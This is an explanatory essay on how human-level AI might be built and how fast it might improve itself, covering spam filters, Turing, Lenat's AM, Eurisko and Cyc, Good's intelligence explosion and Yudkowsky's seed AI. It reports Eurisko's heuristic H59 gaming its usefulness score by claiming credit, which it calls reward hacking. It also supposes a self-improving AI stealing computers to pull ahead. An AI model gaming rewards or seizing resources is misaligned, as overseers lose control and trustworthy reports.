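# Timelines and routes to human-level machine intelligence: hand-programmed systems versus learned ones

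## Two separate questions: how the machine is made, and who improves it

Human-level artificial intelligence (AI) means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, at least as well as they do. Many writers call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Forecasters disagree widely about when it will arrive, partly because of an older disagreement about how to build it. In 1950, Alan Turing estimated how many programmers the job would need. Since then, some researchers have expected people to program such a machine piece by piece, while others have expected to train it from experience.

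People also disagree about who will improve the machine once it is built. Human engineers might keep improving it in small steps, as they do with cars and aircraft, or AI systems might take over the work and speed it up. This question is separate from how the machine is made, though people often argue as if answering one settled the other.

### One task, done both ways

A programmer can write a junk mail filter by reading a lot of junk mail, noticing what it has in common and turning that into rules. Microsoft shipped such a filter with Outlook 2000. It had 58 patterns, one of which caught any message whose body contained ",000", two exclamation marks and a dollar sign.

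Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues (2000), in *An Experimental Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering*, tried those patterns on 481 spam messages and 618 legitimate ones that one of the researchers had received. They then built a second filter without writing any list of suspicious words. A person sorted the mail into two piles, a program counted how often each word turned up in each pile, and the filter kept the words that best separated them. For a new message it works out the odds of spam:

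odds of spam = (share of spam ÷ share of legitimate mail) × (one factor for each word on the list)

Each factor compares how common the word's presence, or its absence, is in spam and in legitimate mail. If "adult" appeared in 20% of spam and 1% of legitimate messages (invented figures), finding it would multiply the odds that a message is spam by 20. The researchers' mail had 481 spam messages and 618 legitimate ones, so that word alone would raise the odds from about 0.8 to about 16. The filter blocks a message if the odds pass a threshold, which the user sets by deciding how many junk messages getting through would be as bad as losing one legitimate message. The filter would block this message at a threshold of 9 but not at 999.

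With the two kinds of error weighted equally, the written patterns caught 53% of the spam and the trained filter caught 84%. About 95% of what each blocked was spam. The comparison slightly favors the trained filter, which learned from the same person's mail, while Microsoft wrote its patterns for everybody. But someone has to tailor written patterns by hand, and do it again when spammers change their wording, while a trained filter needs only a fresh batch of sorted mail. When one lost message counted as badly as 999 pieces of junk, the user was better off with no filter than with either method.

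In a hand-programmed system, people write the knowledge and rules explicitly. In a learned system, the behaviour comes mostly from numbers that a training procedure adjusts using data or experience. Plenty of software combines the two. For example, some later spam filters ran hundreds of hand-written rules alongside a trained component.

### Training, parameters and compute

The numbers set during training are called parameters. A version of the spam filter that uses fifty words has 101 parameters: two frequencies for each word, plus the overall share of spam. Kimi K3, a language model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion, as Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*.

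Models of that size learn by a different procedure from counting words. Today's leading models are neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple connected units. Most of the parameters are weights, the strengths of those connections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that the training program adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, so that it does better on its examples, and repeats this over billions or trillions of them. In a network for images, the first layers may learn to detect edges, and deeper layers combine edges into shapes and then faces. Programmers don't write a rule for what a face looks like, but people still write the training program, choose the data, and put a lot of labour into post-training, a later stage that refines the model for use.

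Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or run a system. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. If everyone alive did one sum a second nonstop, they would need about 400 million years to do that many. Epoch AI, a research group, calculates in its *Data Insights* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

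A developer can get a better model by using more compute or by using a better method, which a person or a machine has to find. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it improved by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, based on the compute needed to train a model to predict text as well as GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019.

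### Who does the improving

A machine can learn without improving its own method. New mail changes the spam filter's 101 numbers but cannot change its method, which human researchers designed and tried to improve. Androutsopoulos and colleagues chose the formula. They also tested whether it helped to reduce words to their base form ("earned" to "earn") or to ignore the hundred most common words in English, and found no clear benefit from either.

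In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, and so set off an "intelligence explosion". His argument applies whether programmers wrote the first such machine or trained it.

Together, the two questions give four combinations. The first is a hand-programmed system that people improve. An example is Cyc, a store of common-sense knowledge that its makers began typing in by hand in 1984.

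| | People do most of the improving | AI systems do most of the improving |
|---|---|---|
| **People write the ability** | Cyc, which staff extend fact by fact and rule by rule | A hand-written program that rewrites its own code, as Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined in the 2000s (hypothetical at human level) |
| **Training produces the ability** | GPT-2, which human researchers designed, trained and then improved on | Trained models that carry out AI research themselves (so far only in part) |

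The left-hand column is gradual engineering, in which people make most of the improvements in many small steps, without runaway feedback from AI. The right-hand column depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then contributes more. Writers use this term very loosely. Cunningham and colleagues point out that some apply it to any technology that helps improve itself, which includes almost everything since the first stone tools, while others reserve it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement.

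Two narrower terms avoid some of the trouble. Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress keeps speeding up even if human labour and computing power stop growing. An intelligence explosion is an AI-driven speed-up that packs years of AI progress into months or less. AI could well contribute to its own improvement without causing either. For example, each new model might help build the next one, but the remaining problems might get harder faster than the models get better at helping.

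The line between the columns is therefore a matter of degree, and it is moving in the bottom row. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it described the system as "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself" (quoted in Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND). "Instrumental" could mean anything from fixing bugs to having the main idea. According to Epoch AI, the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use was doubling roughly every month by October 2026. This measures how much the researchers use the tools, not how much faster their research goes.

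The limits on progress depend on both how a system is made and who improves it. A project like Cyc can go only as fast as people can write down what they know. Human researchers working on trained models need chips, data and good ideas. If AI systems do the research, the number of researchers may stop being the limit, and progress would then depend on whether some other input fails to improve and holds back the whole process.

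### When it arrives, and how fast things go after that

A timeline is a forecast of when a stated level of AI will arrive. Careful forecasters give probabilities by year instead of a single date. Takeoff is the transition from AI of modest importance to AI far beyond human ability, and people usually ask how long it will take.

A late arrival of human-level AI could be followed by a fast takeoff, and an early arrival by a slow one. In one hypothetical case, human-level AI first appears in 2070 and immediately takes over AI research, and eight months later there are systems far beyond any team of humans. In another, it appears in 2030, but every further step needs new chip factories, new power stations and slow experiments, so AI does not get far beyond human ability until 2060. The slow takeoff therefore ends ten years before the fast one begins. It also gives governments thirty years to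 revise their laws while they can observe human-level AI. With the fast takeoff, governments have forty more years to prepare before human-level AI exists, but only eight months to observe it and respond before AI is far beyond human ability.

The term "slow takeoff" is easy to misread. The forum post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* opens with its writer admitting to having long taken it to mean what people now call long timelines. Writers also disagree about what to time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measured from roughly human-level AI to AI vastly beyond the combined intellect of humanity. On his scale, which *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* sets out, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries and a fast one lasts minutes, hours or days. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, starts earlier,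 when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, and stops at 100%. Ajeya Cotra prefers to track physical technology, such as batteries and spacecraft. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, she describes a "slow" view on which the world goes from automated science to something out of science fiction within a matter of years, which is too fast to count as slow on Bostrom's scale.

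Forethought, in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, expects a slower takeoff if AI research is fully automated in 2045 rather than 2027. One plausible reason is that AI may be hard to improve, which would both delay full automation and slow progress afterward. But if the difficulty is held fixed and only the usefulness of earlier systems varies, a more gradual takeoff goes with reaching human level sooner, because those systems can do some of the research and attract investment. In Davidson's model, too, counting the work that these earlier systems do shortens timelines.

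### What counts as human-level

A forecast date for AGI means little without a definition of AGI. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts about a strictly defined version, as it reports in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The system had to be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. It also had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation and on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and, if so, a median year of 2050. Because the 2050 date assumes that agreement, the two answers together imply a chance of only about 40% by 2050.

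Forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction site, had a median of about 2033 for AGI in early 2026, but Sarma and colleagues note that the site's test sets a lower bar than many definitions do. The forecasts also come from different people, so the gap cannot be attributed to wording alone. A large 2023 survey of AI researchers gives cleaner evidence because it asked about two milestones. The median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A machine that beat people at every task could presumably do any job made up of those tasks, so the 69-year difference is hard to justify.

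Some disputes disappear once people say which event they mean. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, usually inside the company that built it, when it is widely used, and when it measurably changes the economy. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Other disputes remain, and people in the same organisation still reach very different conclusions from the same data.

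The definition also changes the apparent speed of takeoff. Cotra observes that people with the shortest timelines tend to have a milder AGI in mind, which lengthens the period between their AGI and radical superintelligence. In the invented case that ran from 2030 to 2060, someone with a stricter test might say that human-level AI arrived only in 2050, so the same events would count as a ten-year takeoff instead of a thirty-year one.

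With these terms defined, the disagreements become questions that evidence can help answer. Why did programming a mind by hand once seem feasible, and how much of today's AI do people still write? What conditions would let AI research done by AI keep accelerating, and do they hold yet? How do forecasters turn a view about the route to human-level AI into a date, and how accurate have such dates been? If people continue to do most of the work of improving AI, how quickly would economies and working lives change?

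## Programming a mind by hand, 1950 to 1994

### Turing's estimate

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test he called the imitation game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. Turing expected that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of guessing right after five minutes. He thought the obstacle was mainly programming rather than hardware, because the parts of existing computers that corresponded to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do.

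To judge the size of that problem, he began with memory. Estimates of the brain's storage capacity ran from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits. Turing leaned towards the low end and guessed that people use most of it to retain what they have seen. He said he would be surprised if a machine needed more than 10^9 digits to play the game well, which by his figures is half the capacity of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He himself wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he reckoned that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might do the job:

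60 people × 1,000 digits × 365 days × 50 years ≈ 1.1 billion digits

Turing's estimate assumed that the sixty workers would take few or no days off. At 250 working days a year, they would have written three quarters of the program after fifty years and would have needed almost seventeen more to finish. He also assumed that they would discard none of their work and would know what to write. Even with these assumptions, programming a mind by hand would take 3,000 years of labour, and he thought a quicker method desirable.

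### The child machine

Alan Turing proposed writing a program that imitates a child's mind, rather than an adult's, and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets, so that programmers could imitate it fairly easily. He expected that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child.

Turing did not expect anyone to get the child machine right at the first attempt. The experimenter would have to teach one, see how well it learned, change the design and try again. He compared this to evolution, with the machine's structure corresponding to hereditary material, changes in the structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that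 would fix it, instead of waiting for a chance mutation. In this plan the machine gets its abilities from training, while people keep improving its design.

Turing had already used rewards and punishments to teach a few things to a small child machine, though his methods were too unorthodox for him to call the experiment a success. He saw that these signals carry very little information. A child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, and was hit for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. So he wanted the teacher to be able to give the machine instructions in a symbolic language as well. He left open whether programmers should make the child machine as simple as possible or build in a complete system of logic from the start. He warned that its teacher would often have little idea what was going on inside it.

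In the same paper Turing asked whether a machine could have ideas that led to further ideas. He compared minds to atomic piles, the nuclear reactors of his day. A neutron that enters a pile below the critical size causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance keeps growing. He thought most human minds were below the critical size and produced less than one idea for each idea they were given, while a few produced a whole theory. He didn't know whether anyone could build a machine that did the same. Three decades later Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, was working on almost the same question with programs he wrote by hand.

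### Expert systems and their rules

By then the most practical products of hand-programming were expert systems, which give advice in one specialised field. An expert system has two main parts. The knowledge base holds what specialists know, mostly as if-then rules. The inference engine is a procedure for applying rules on any subject.

Suppose a system for skin complaints contains these two (invented) rules:

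- If the patient has reddish spots that began on the face, then the rash is typical of measles.
- If the rash is typical of measles and the patient has had no vaccination, then suspect measles.

An inference engine can work forward from the facts. A nurse types in the spots, where they began and the missing vaccination. The first rule's conditions hold, so the engine adds that rule's conclusion to the list of facts, which lets it apply the second rule. It can also work backward from a possible diagnosis. To test for measles, it searches for a rule that ends in measles and checks that rule's two conditions, using the first rule for one and prompting the nurse for the other. Either way, it can list the rules it used, so a doctor can check the reasoning. Programmers can add a rule without changing the engine.

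Getting the rules was the hard part. Typically an engineer interviewed a specialist, wrote down some rules, tried them on real cases, showed the specialist the mistakes and started again. Specialists often know what to do but can't explain how they know, and a new rule can interfere with old ones. Engineers then had to repeat the whole process for each new field, because rules about skin, for example, don't help with engines. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) named this labour in *CYC* as one of the two main limits on large software. The other was brittleness, meaning that programs tended to fail on problems their builders had not foreseen.

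The two limits are connected. *Common Sense Reasoning*, a later paper on Lenat's work, attributes brittleness mainly to a lack of common sense. Its example is a program for diagnosing skin diseases, which may well diagnose measles if someone gives it a description of a rusty car with reddish spots. A rule that inanimate objects don't catch diseases would prevent this, but no dermatologist would think to mention it in an interview.

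### AM, a program that looked for mathematics

An obvious way to avoid the interviews was to have the program find knowledge itself. In his doctoral thesis, *AM*, Lenat (1976) described a program that searched for interesting ideas in elementary mathematics. He gave it 115 simple concepts, such as equality and the union of two sets, and about 250 heuristics, which are rules of thumb that suggest what might be worth trying. Each concept had 25 fields for its definition, examples, generalisations and so on, most of which started empty.

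AM kept a list of tasks, such as filling in the blank for a concept's examples, along with the reasons for doing each. It repeatedly took the task with the best reasons and ran the heuristics that applied. The heuristics could fill in the blank, add tasks to the list, or create a new concept with blanks of its own.

AM arrived at numbers by starting from equality. It looked for examples of equal things and found very few. One of its heuristics was that if almost nothing passes a test, a looser test might be more interesting, so AM loosened "equal" to "has the same length". It used another heuristic to put lists of the same length into a standard form, replacing every item with the letter T, so that any list of five things became five Ts. These rows of Ts could serve as the counting numbers. AM went on to multiplication and to its reverse, finding factors. Another heuristic was to look at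 extreme cases, and the numbers with the fewest factors are the primes. By restricting addition to primes, AM came to Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. It didn't prove anything, because it only looked for patterns in examples.

Mathematicians already knew everything on that list, and Lenat wrote that AM had found no mathematics new to humanity purely by itself. He also reported that its best ideas bore results only when a person, usually Lenat, developed them by hand. Haase, who rebuilt part of AM, found in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that people had also helped by interpreting its output. AM had produced rows of Ts, which Lenat named "Numbers", and readers then supplied the rest of what the word means. The heuristic that made the rows could recognise only a few simple differences between lists and could do nothing with its own results, so it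 worked only once.

AM eventually stopped making progress. In Turing's terms, it was below the critical size. Lenat thought this was because AM could create new concepts but no powerful new heuristics, and its heuristics for sets became less useful as it moved further from sets. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM's behaviour a success but the research method a failure, because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to explain why it worked and why it stopped.

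### Eurisko, and heuristics that changed heuristics

Lenat's remedy was to have the program explore heuristics as another subject. After about six years, this work produced Eurisko, which *EURISKO* (1983) describes in detail. If a program can improve the rules by which it makes discoveries, it might discover still better rules. I. J. Good had imagined such a loop in 1965, and Eurisko was a small working attempt at one.

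AM had made new concepts by editing short pieces of code in Lisp, a programming language that suits mathematics unusually well. Changing one word in the two-line definition of "a set of sets" could turn it into "a list of lists", which is also a sensible idea. At first this method failed for heuristics, because their code often ran to more than a page and a small change nearly always ruined it. Lenat therefore broke each heuristic into many labelled parts, such as a quick check of whether the rule might apply, a slower check of whether it really did, and the instructions for creating a new concept. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and small edits began to produce useful rules.

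One of Lenat's examples shows the loop at work:

1. A heuristic called H12 had succeeded many times. Another heuristic advised generalising anything with a good record, so Eurisko put that task on its list.
2. The quick check in H12 joined several conditions with "and". Eurisko made a copy with "or" instead.
3. The copy passed its quick check far more often, but it was really relevant no more often than before. Eurisko deleted it.
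4. Eurisko then wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One said never to replace "and" with "or" in a condition.
5. It gave each of these only some chance of being followed and recorded how they did. That one and a variant of another became permanent.

A heuristic called H59 rose almost to the top score for usefulness, and Lenat could not at first see why. Whenever another rule produced a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Researchers now call this kind of behavior reward hacking. Any rule could alter the rest of the program, including any safeguards Lenat might add, so he had to set aside a small part of the code that the rules could not change. One of the first heuristics to be deleted was a new rule that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be removed.

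### The fleet, and who deserved the credit

Eurisko's best-known success was in a national tournament for the war game *Traveller*. Entrants had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on a fleet of up to 100 spaceships, each with about 50 adjustable features, and the rules ran to more than a hundred pages. Lenat typed in 146 concepts covering the game and a conventional starting fleet of twenty large ships. Eurisko changed the design, simulated a battle between the old fleet and the new one, and tried to turn whatever had made the difference into a rule for later designs.

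Eurisko ended up with 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and covered in small weapons. Nearly everyone else brought about twenty big, fast ships. In a typical first exchange of fire, Eurisko lost 15 ships and the enemy lost 5, which left 81 against 15. Most opponents gave up within two rounds. Eurisko won in 1981, and after the organisers changed the rules, it won again in 1982 with a very different fleet.

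Lenat acknowledged that Eurisko had discovered loopholes in the rules but very little about naval warfare. For instance, a hit on a ship's crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. A person could find some of these loopholes too, since the runner-up in 1981 had a similar but less extreme fleet.

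Lenat reported that after about every twelve hours of machine time he went through the results, threw out heuristics he thought wrong and rewarded the ones he liked. Over 1,300 hours, that comes to roughly a hundred rounds of human selection. He gave himself 60% of the credit and Eurisko 40%, and thought that neither could have won alone. Although Eurisko was famous for improving itself, much of the selection depended on the experimenter's judgment, as Turing had proposed.

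Results elsewhere were mixed. In circuit design, where Eurisko could also test its ideas by simulation, it found a compact new device that performed two logical operations at once. In mathematics it considered about a thousand new concepts over 500 hours and kept 200, including 11 valuable heuristics, but it found no powerful new heuristics specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat suspected that great mathematicians had left little in the field to discover, or that he had represented it too rigidly. When he let Eurisko change the code that controlled its own operation, the changes always caused bugs.

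Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), conceded that discovering new heuristics was much harder than it had first seemed. They attributed much of AM's success to the match between Lisp and mathematics. A self-improving program can't rely on such a match, because it will eventually reach a subject that its notation doesn't suit. Eurisko could invent new kinds of labelled parts to help with this, about one for every seven heuristics it found, but this didn't keep it going indefinitely.

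### Why Lenat turned to common sense

Lenat came to think that both programs had stopped because they had too little knowledge. In *When Will Machines Learn?* (1989), he argued that most learning happens at the fringe of what the learner already knows. People grasp a new thing by relating it to an old one, often through analogy. Someone who knows about both medicine and war, for example, can ask what the military equivalent of vaccination would be. The more people know, the more they can relate a new fact to, and the faster they learn. Eurisko held about ten thousand pieces of knowledge, while Lenat estimated that a six-year-old has about a billion.

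Lenat saw two ways to get a machine to that point. Researchers could work out all the instincts and abilities of a newborn, build them into a machine with a body, and raise it for years, including sending it to kindergarten. This is Turing's child machine with much more built in at the start, and with a body, which Turing thought it could do without. The other way, which Lenat called priming the pump, was to write down the tens of millions of commonly known facts, methods and stories that people don't bother to print.

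In WIRED's *CYC-O* (1994), Douglas Lenat recalled noticing in about 1983 that nearly every branch of AI was hitting "the same brick wall", the lack of common sense. The following year he and Mary Shepherd began the Cyc project, an attempt to program common sense by hand, at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. He later wrote that they knew their chances were small but saw no alternative.

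Cyc is the usual example of hand-programming, but entering knowledge by hand was only supposed to be the first stage. Once the system knew enough, it would read, ask questions and learn for itself. Lenat and Turing differed on how much people would have to write before teaching could begin. Turing hoped it would be very little, while Lenat thought that a learner that started with almost no knowledge would hardly learn anything.

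### What people typed into Cyc

The entries described in *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) include the facts that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table. Such facts matter when a machine reads text. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence," "they" refers to the police, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated," it refers to the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both cases, so a reader relies on knowledge of police and demonstrators to choose correctly.

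Staff wrote each fact as a statement in a formal language so the system could combine it with others by logic. Many of the difficulties came from exceptions. You can usually see a person's nose and not their heart, but a surgeon may see the heart, and in the dark you can see neither. The team came to treat most statements as true by default and to file each under the contexts where it held. At first they also gave every statement a numerical degree of certainty, but they stopped because dozens of people were inventing figures for hundreds of thousands of rules, and no one could keep the figures consistent. Instead, the system collected arguments for and against a conclusion and compared them.

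One general rule could replace many separate statements. Cyc covered about a thousand occupations, and recording that surgeons are rarely masons, that doctors are rarely plumbers and so on would have taken around a million statements. The team instead wrote one rule saying that two occupations seldom overlap unless one is a type of the other, and then listed those exceptions, such as surgeons, who are a type of doctor.

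### A date for the crossover

By 1989 Lenat thought the plan was working. Each new fact needed less effort than the last, because the concepts it relied on were already in the system. Cyc could also suggest likely entries to its editors and flag conflicts and gaps.

Cyc held about half a million entries. Lenat expected it to hold about 5 million by the middle of 1990 and 50 million by the end of 1994. At roughly that point, he thought, it would become cheaper to let Cyc learn mostly on its own from online texts than to keep typing in entries. The project had begun in September 1984, and he still expected this crossover ten years after the start, as originally planned, so he gave September 1, 1994 as a tongue-in-cheek date for when machines would learn.

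The exact day was a joke, but the schedule was serious and required a sharp acceleration. The first half million entries had taken about five years. To reach five million by mid-1990, the team had to add nine times as many in little more than a year. The crossover point of 50 million was a guess. Lenat had a plausible argument that knowledge speeds up learning, but there was no evidence for where the crossover lay because nobody had ever seen a system pass such a point.

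In the 1995 report, Lenat estimated that Cyc had taken a person-century of work so far. Staff had written about a million axioms, using a vocabulary of about 100,000 concepts, and Cyc had derived millions more statements from them. A million is 2% of the 1989 figure of 50 million, but the two numbers probably count different units. The 1989 figure counted entries in a system of forms like those in AM, and the team had since moved to a more expressive logical language. Lenat thought the exact number of statements unimportant, as the example of the occupations suggests.

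The crossover to learning is a better test because it doesn't depend on what counts as an entry. Lenat now described the original plan as a million axioms, with learning to begin in the mid-1990s. Cyc had the axioms but hadn't reached the crossover. He wrote that the project was moving towards it and that his hopes for the next ten years were very high. Ten years later, Witbrock, Matuszek and colleagues reported in *Knowledge Begets Knowledge* (2005) that Cyc knew enough to help people add to its knowledge more effectively, though Lenat had already credited it with some help of that kind in 1989.

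### Forty years on

In *Cyc* (2025), an essay presented as an obituary, Yuxi Liu puts the Cyc project's eventual totals at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million.

| Date | Size of Cyc | What Lenat expected next |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | About 500,000 entries | About 50 million by the end of 1994, then learning mostly on its own |
| 1995 | About 1 million axioms | Great progress in learning and in reading text within ten years |
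| 2001 | About 1.5 million assertions | 100 million by 2007, with help from volunteers on the internet |
| Final total | About 30 million assertions | |

These figures allow a rough check on whether Cyc ever began to learn mostly by itself. In 1995 the project had about 10,000 hand-written statements for each person-year of work, and by the end it had 15,000. The human labour behind each statement therefore fell by about a third in three decades, far less than it should have if Cyc had been doing most of the learning. The average hides a later improvement, since the cost of a statement seems to have dropped about sevenfold after 2015. By then, however, many of the new entries were probably rules that business customers had already written down, which are much easier to formalise than common sense.

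Liu concludes that Cyc failed and that the secrecy of Cycorp, the company that took over the project in the mid-1990s, made things worse. There is no evidence that Cyc has general intelligence. It never took part in public benchmarks, and its known commercial uses rely on methods that other software firms also sell.

Cyc's defenders point to what it does well. Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) argues that machine learning finds correlations rather than causes, needs large amounts of data and cannot explain its results, while Cyc reasons from tens of millions of rules. A column on Cognitive World responds to the complaint that Cyc is small. It says that Google's search engine held 70 billion facts and Cyc only 15 million, but that most of Cyc's were general rules that each covered countless cases, such as the rule that if you own something, you own all its parts. MIT Technology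 Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) described a project with the Cleveland Clinic in which doctors would find patients for a clinical study by typing a question in English. Cyc would also show the reasoning behind each choice.

The ability to explain an answer is an advantage that a hospital may find worth paying for. But Cycorp was selling a product, and the chief executive of its partner company was describing unfinished work. A useful search tool also falls far short of the self-educating machine that Lenat had promised, and none of these defences includes a claim that the crossover happened.

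Some of Lenat's sympathisers defend the aim more than the method. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, fully agrees that a useful AI needs a lot of knowledge of the world built in, but treats how to encode it as a separate question. The economist Robin Hanson was also sympathetic, and in 2023 Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed combining Cyc's kind of reasoning with language models. Cyc's failure counts against the claim that people could type in enough common sense, in a reasonable time, for the machine to take over the task, but not against the broader view that a machine needs common sense.

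Even that claim could still be true, since the critical size might be larger than Lenat thought. He estimated that a six-year-old knows a billion things. One person writing 15,000 statements a year would need about 67,000 years to write a billion, more than twenty times the labour Turing estimated for the whole mind. A better notation or team might reduce that a good deal, and one project can't rule that out. But Cyc had already used two thirds of the labour Turing allowed, and it wasn't clear that more money would have helped, because nobody could tell how far away the crossover was.

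Nor did the missed date show that Turing's method would succeed. In 1994 no trained program had the common sense of a six-year-old either.

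## Self-improvement against gradual engineering, 1965 to 2019

Lenat expected people to type in tens of millions of facts before a machine could teach itself. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on early computers, thought people could stop much sooner if the machine took over designing machines.

### Good's argument

*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) says Good first described the idea in 1959. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) planned to train the machine much as Turing had suggested, with demonstrations, rewards and punishments, and later with conversation. He thought the main difficulty would be building something with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He expected a machine with a baby's potential to cost many times more, but one with the potential of a baby Newton to cost only slightly more than that. People could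 then educate it, teach it about its own construction, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

In 1965 I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". It would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell us how to keep it under control. People often leave out that condition, but the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge quoted it in *Technological Singularity*. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

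The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt the argument from three premises:

1. *Equivalence.* There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. *Extension.* Soon afterward there will be AI more intelligent than any person.
3. *Amplification.* Soon after that there will be AI as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse.

Each premise makes an exception for a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate decision to stop. Chalmers uses "soon" to mean within decades, though he thinks "within years" would also be reasonable.

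Good's reasoning mainly supports the third premise, and it needs a further assumption, that the gains don't shrink. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the 73rd successor is about a thousand times as intelligent as the first machine. If each gain is instead half the one before (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), no successor is ever more than about 21% more intelligent than the first machine. Every machine designs a better one in both cases, as Good said it would, but only the first case leads to an intelligence explosion.

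The length of a generation matters too. If each takes a year, the first series needs 73 years to reach a thousandfold gain. Chalmers therefore separates the intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. Suppose that human-level AIs need two years of their own working time to double the speed of computers. Once they run on the faster machines, the next doubling takes one calendar year, and the one after it six months:

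2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

In theory, computers would become infinitely fast within four years. The laws of physics would limit their speed, though Chalmers doubts that human brains are anywhere near that limit.

Good had considered an earlier limit. A brain with too many neurons might be impossible to organise, like a business that has grown too large. He thought such a limit unlikely, but he gave no evidence about how fast the returns from adding neurons would diminish below it.

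### Yudkowsky's seed

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, turned Good's argument into a plan. LessWrong's *Seed AI* credits him with the term for a general AI that improves itself by repeatedly rewriting its own source code without human help. People would write a small program they understood well. The program would find a better way to do part of its thinking, rewrite that part, and use the improved version to look for the next change. It might begin with very little intelligence, and after enough rounds hardly any of the original code would be left.

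A seed AI is hand-programmed only at the start. Lenat's staff wrote facts for Cyc, whereas the builders of a seed AI would write procedures for discovering facts and improving procedures. Unlike a trained spam filter, a seed AI would also redesign its own learning method.

According to the forum post *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, Yudkowsky's organisation, the Singularity Institute, was raising money to build such a program in 2006. He believed a small group could do it because only about ten important insights were missing, or perhaps just one or two. He also guessed that a mind about as clever as a person's could run on a 2008 desktop computer, and maybe on a 1996 one.

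Eurisko had already rewritten its own rules and run out of useful changes, so the idea needed an explanation of why another program would keep going. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) used Turing's comparison, a nuclear pile, to frame the question. Each neutron in a pile leads on average to *k* new ones, and the pile reaches Turing's critical size when *k* reaches 1. In the first pile to pass that point, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the neutrons doubled every two minutes. They doubled that slowly only because atoms release about 0.6% of neutrons after a delay. If *k* had been 1.0006 without counting the delayed neutrons, they would have doubled every tenth of a second.

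For AI, *k* stands for how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. Yudkowsky described three cases:

- If *k* is below 1, self-improvement fizzles. Suppose the gain from a piece of work is its logarithm, so that a million units of effort buy an improvement worth six. Adding those six to the next million buys practically nothing more.
- If *k* is just above 1, AI joins an economy that already grows by reinvesting what it produces. Growth speeds up gradually as AI does more of the work.
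- If *k* is well above 1 and the returns come quickly, one AI may rewrite its software, rent or steal more computers, and pull away before anyone has had time to build a new chip factory.

He did not claim that anyone could calculate *k*. His reasons for expecting the third case came largely from a long argument with the economist Robin Hanson.

### The debate with Hanson

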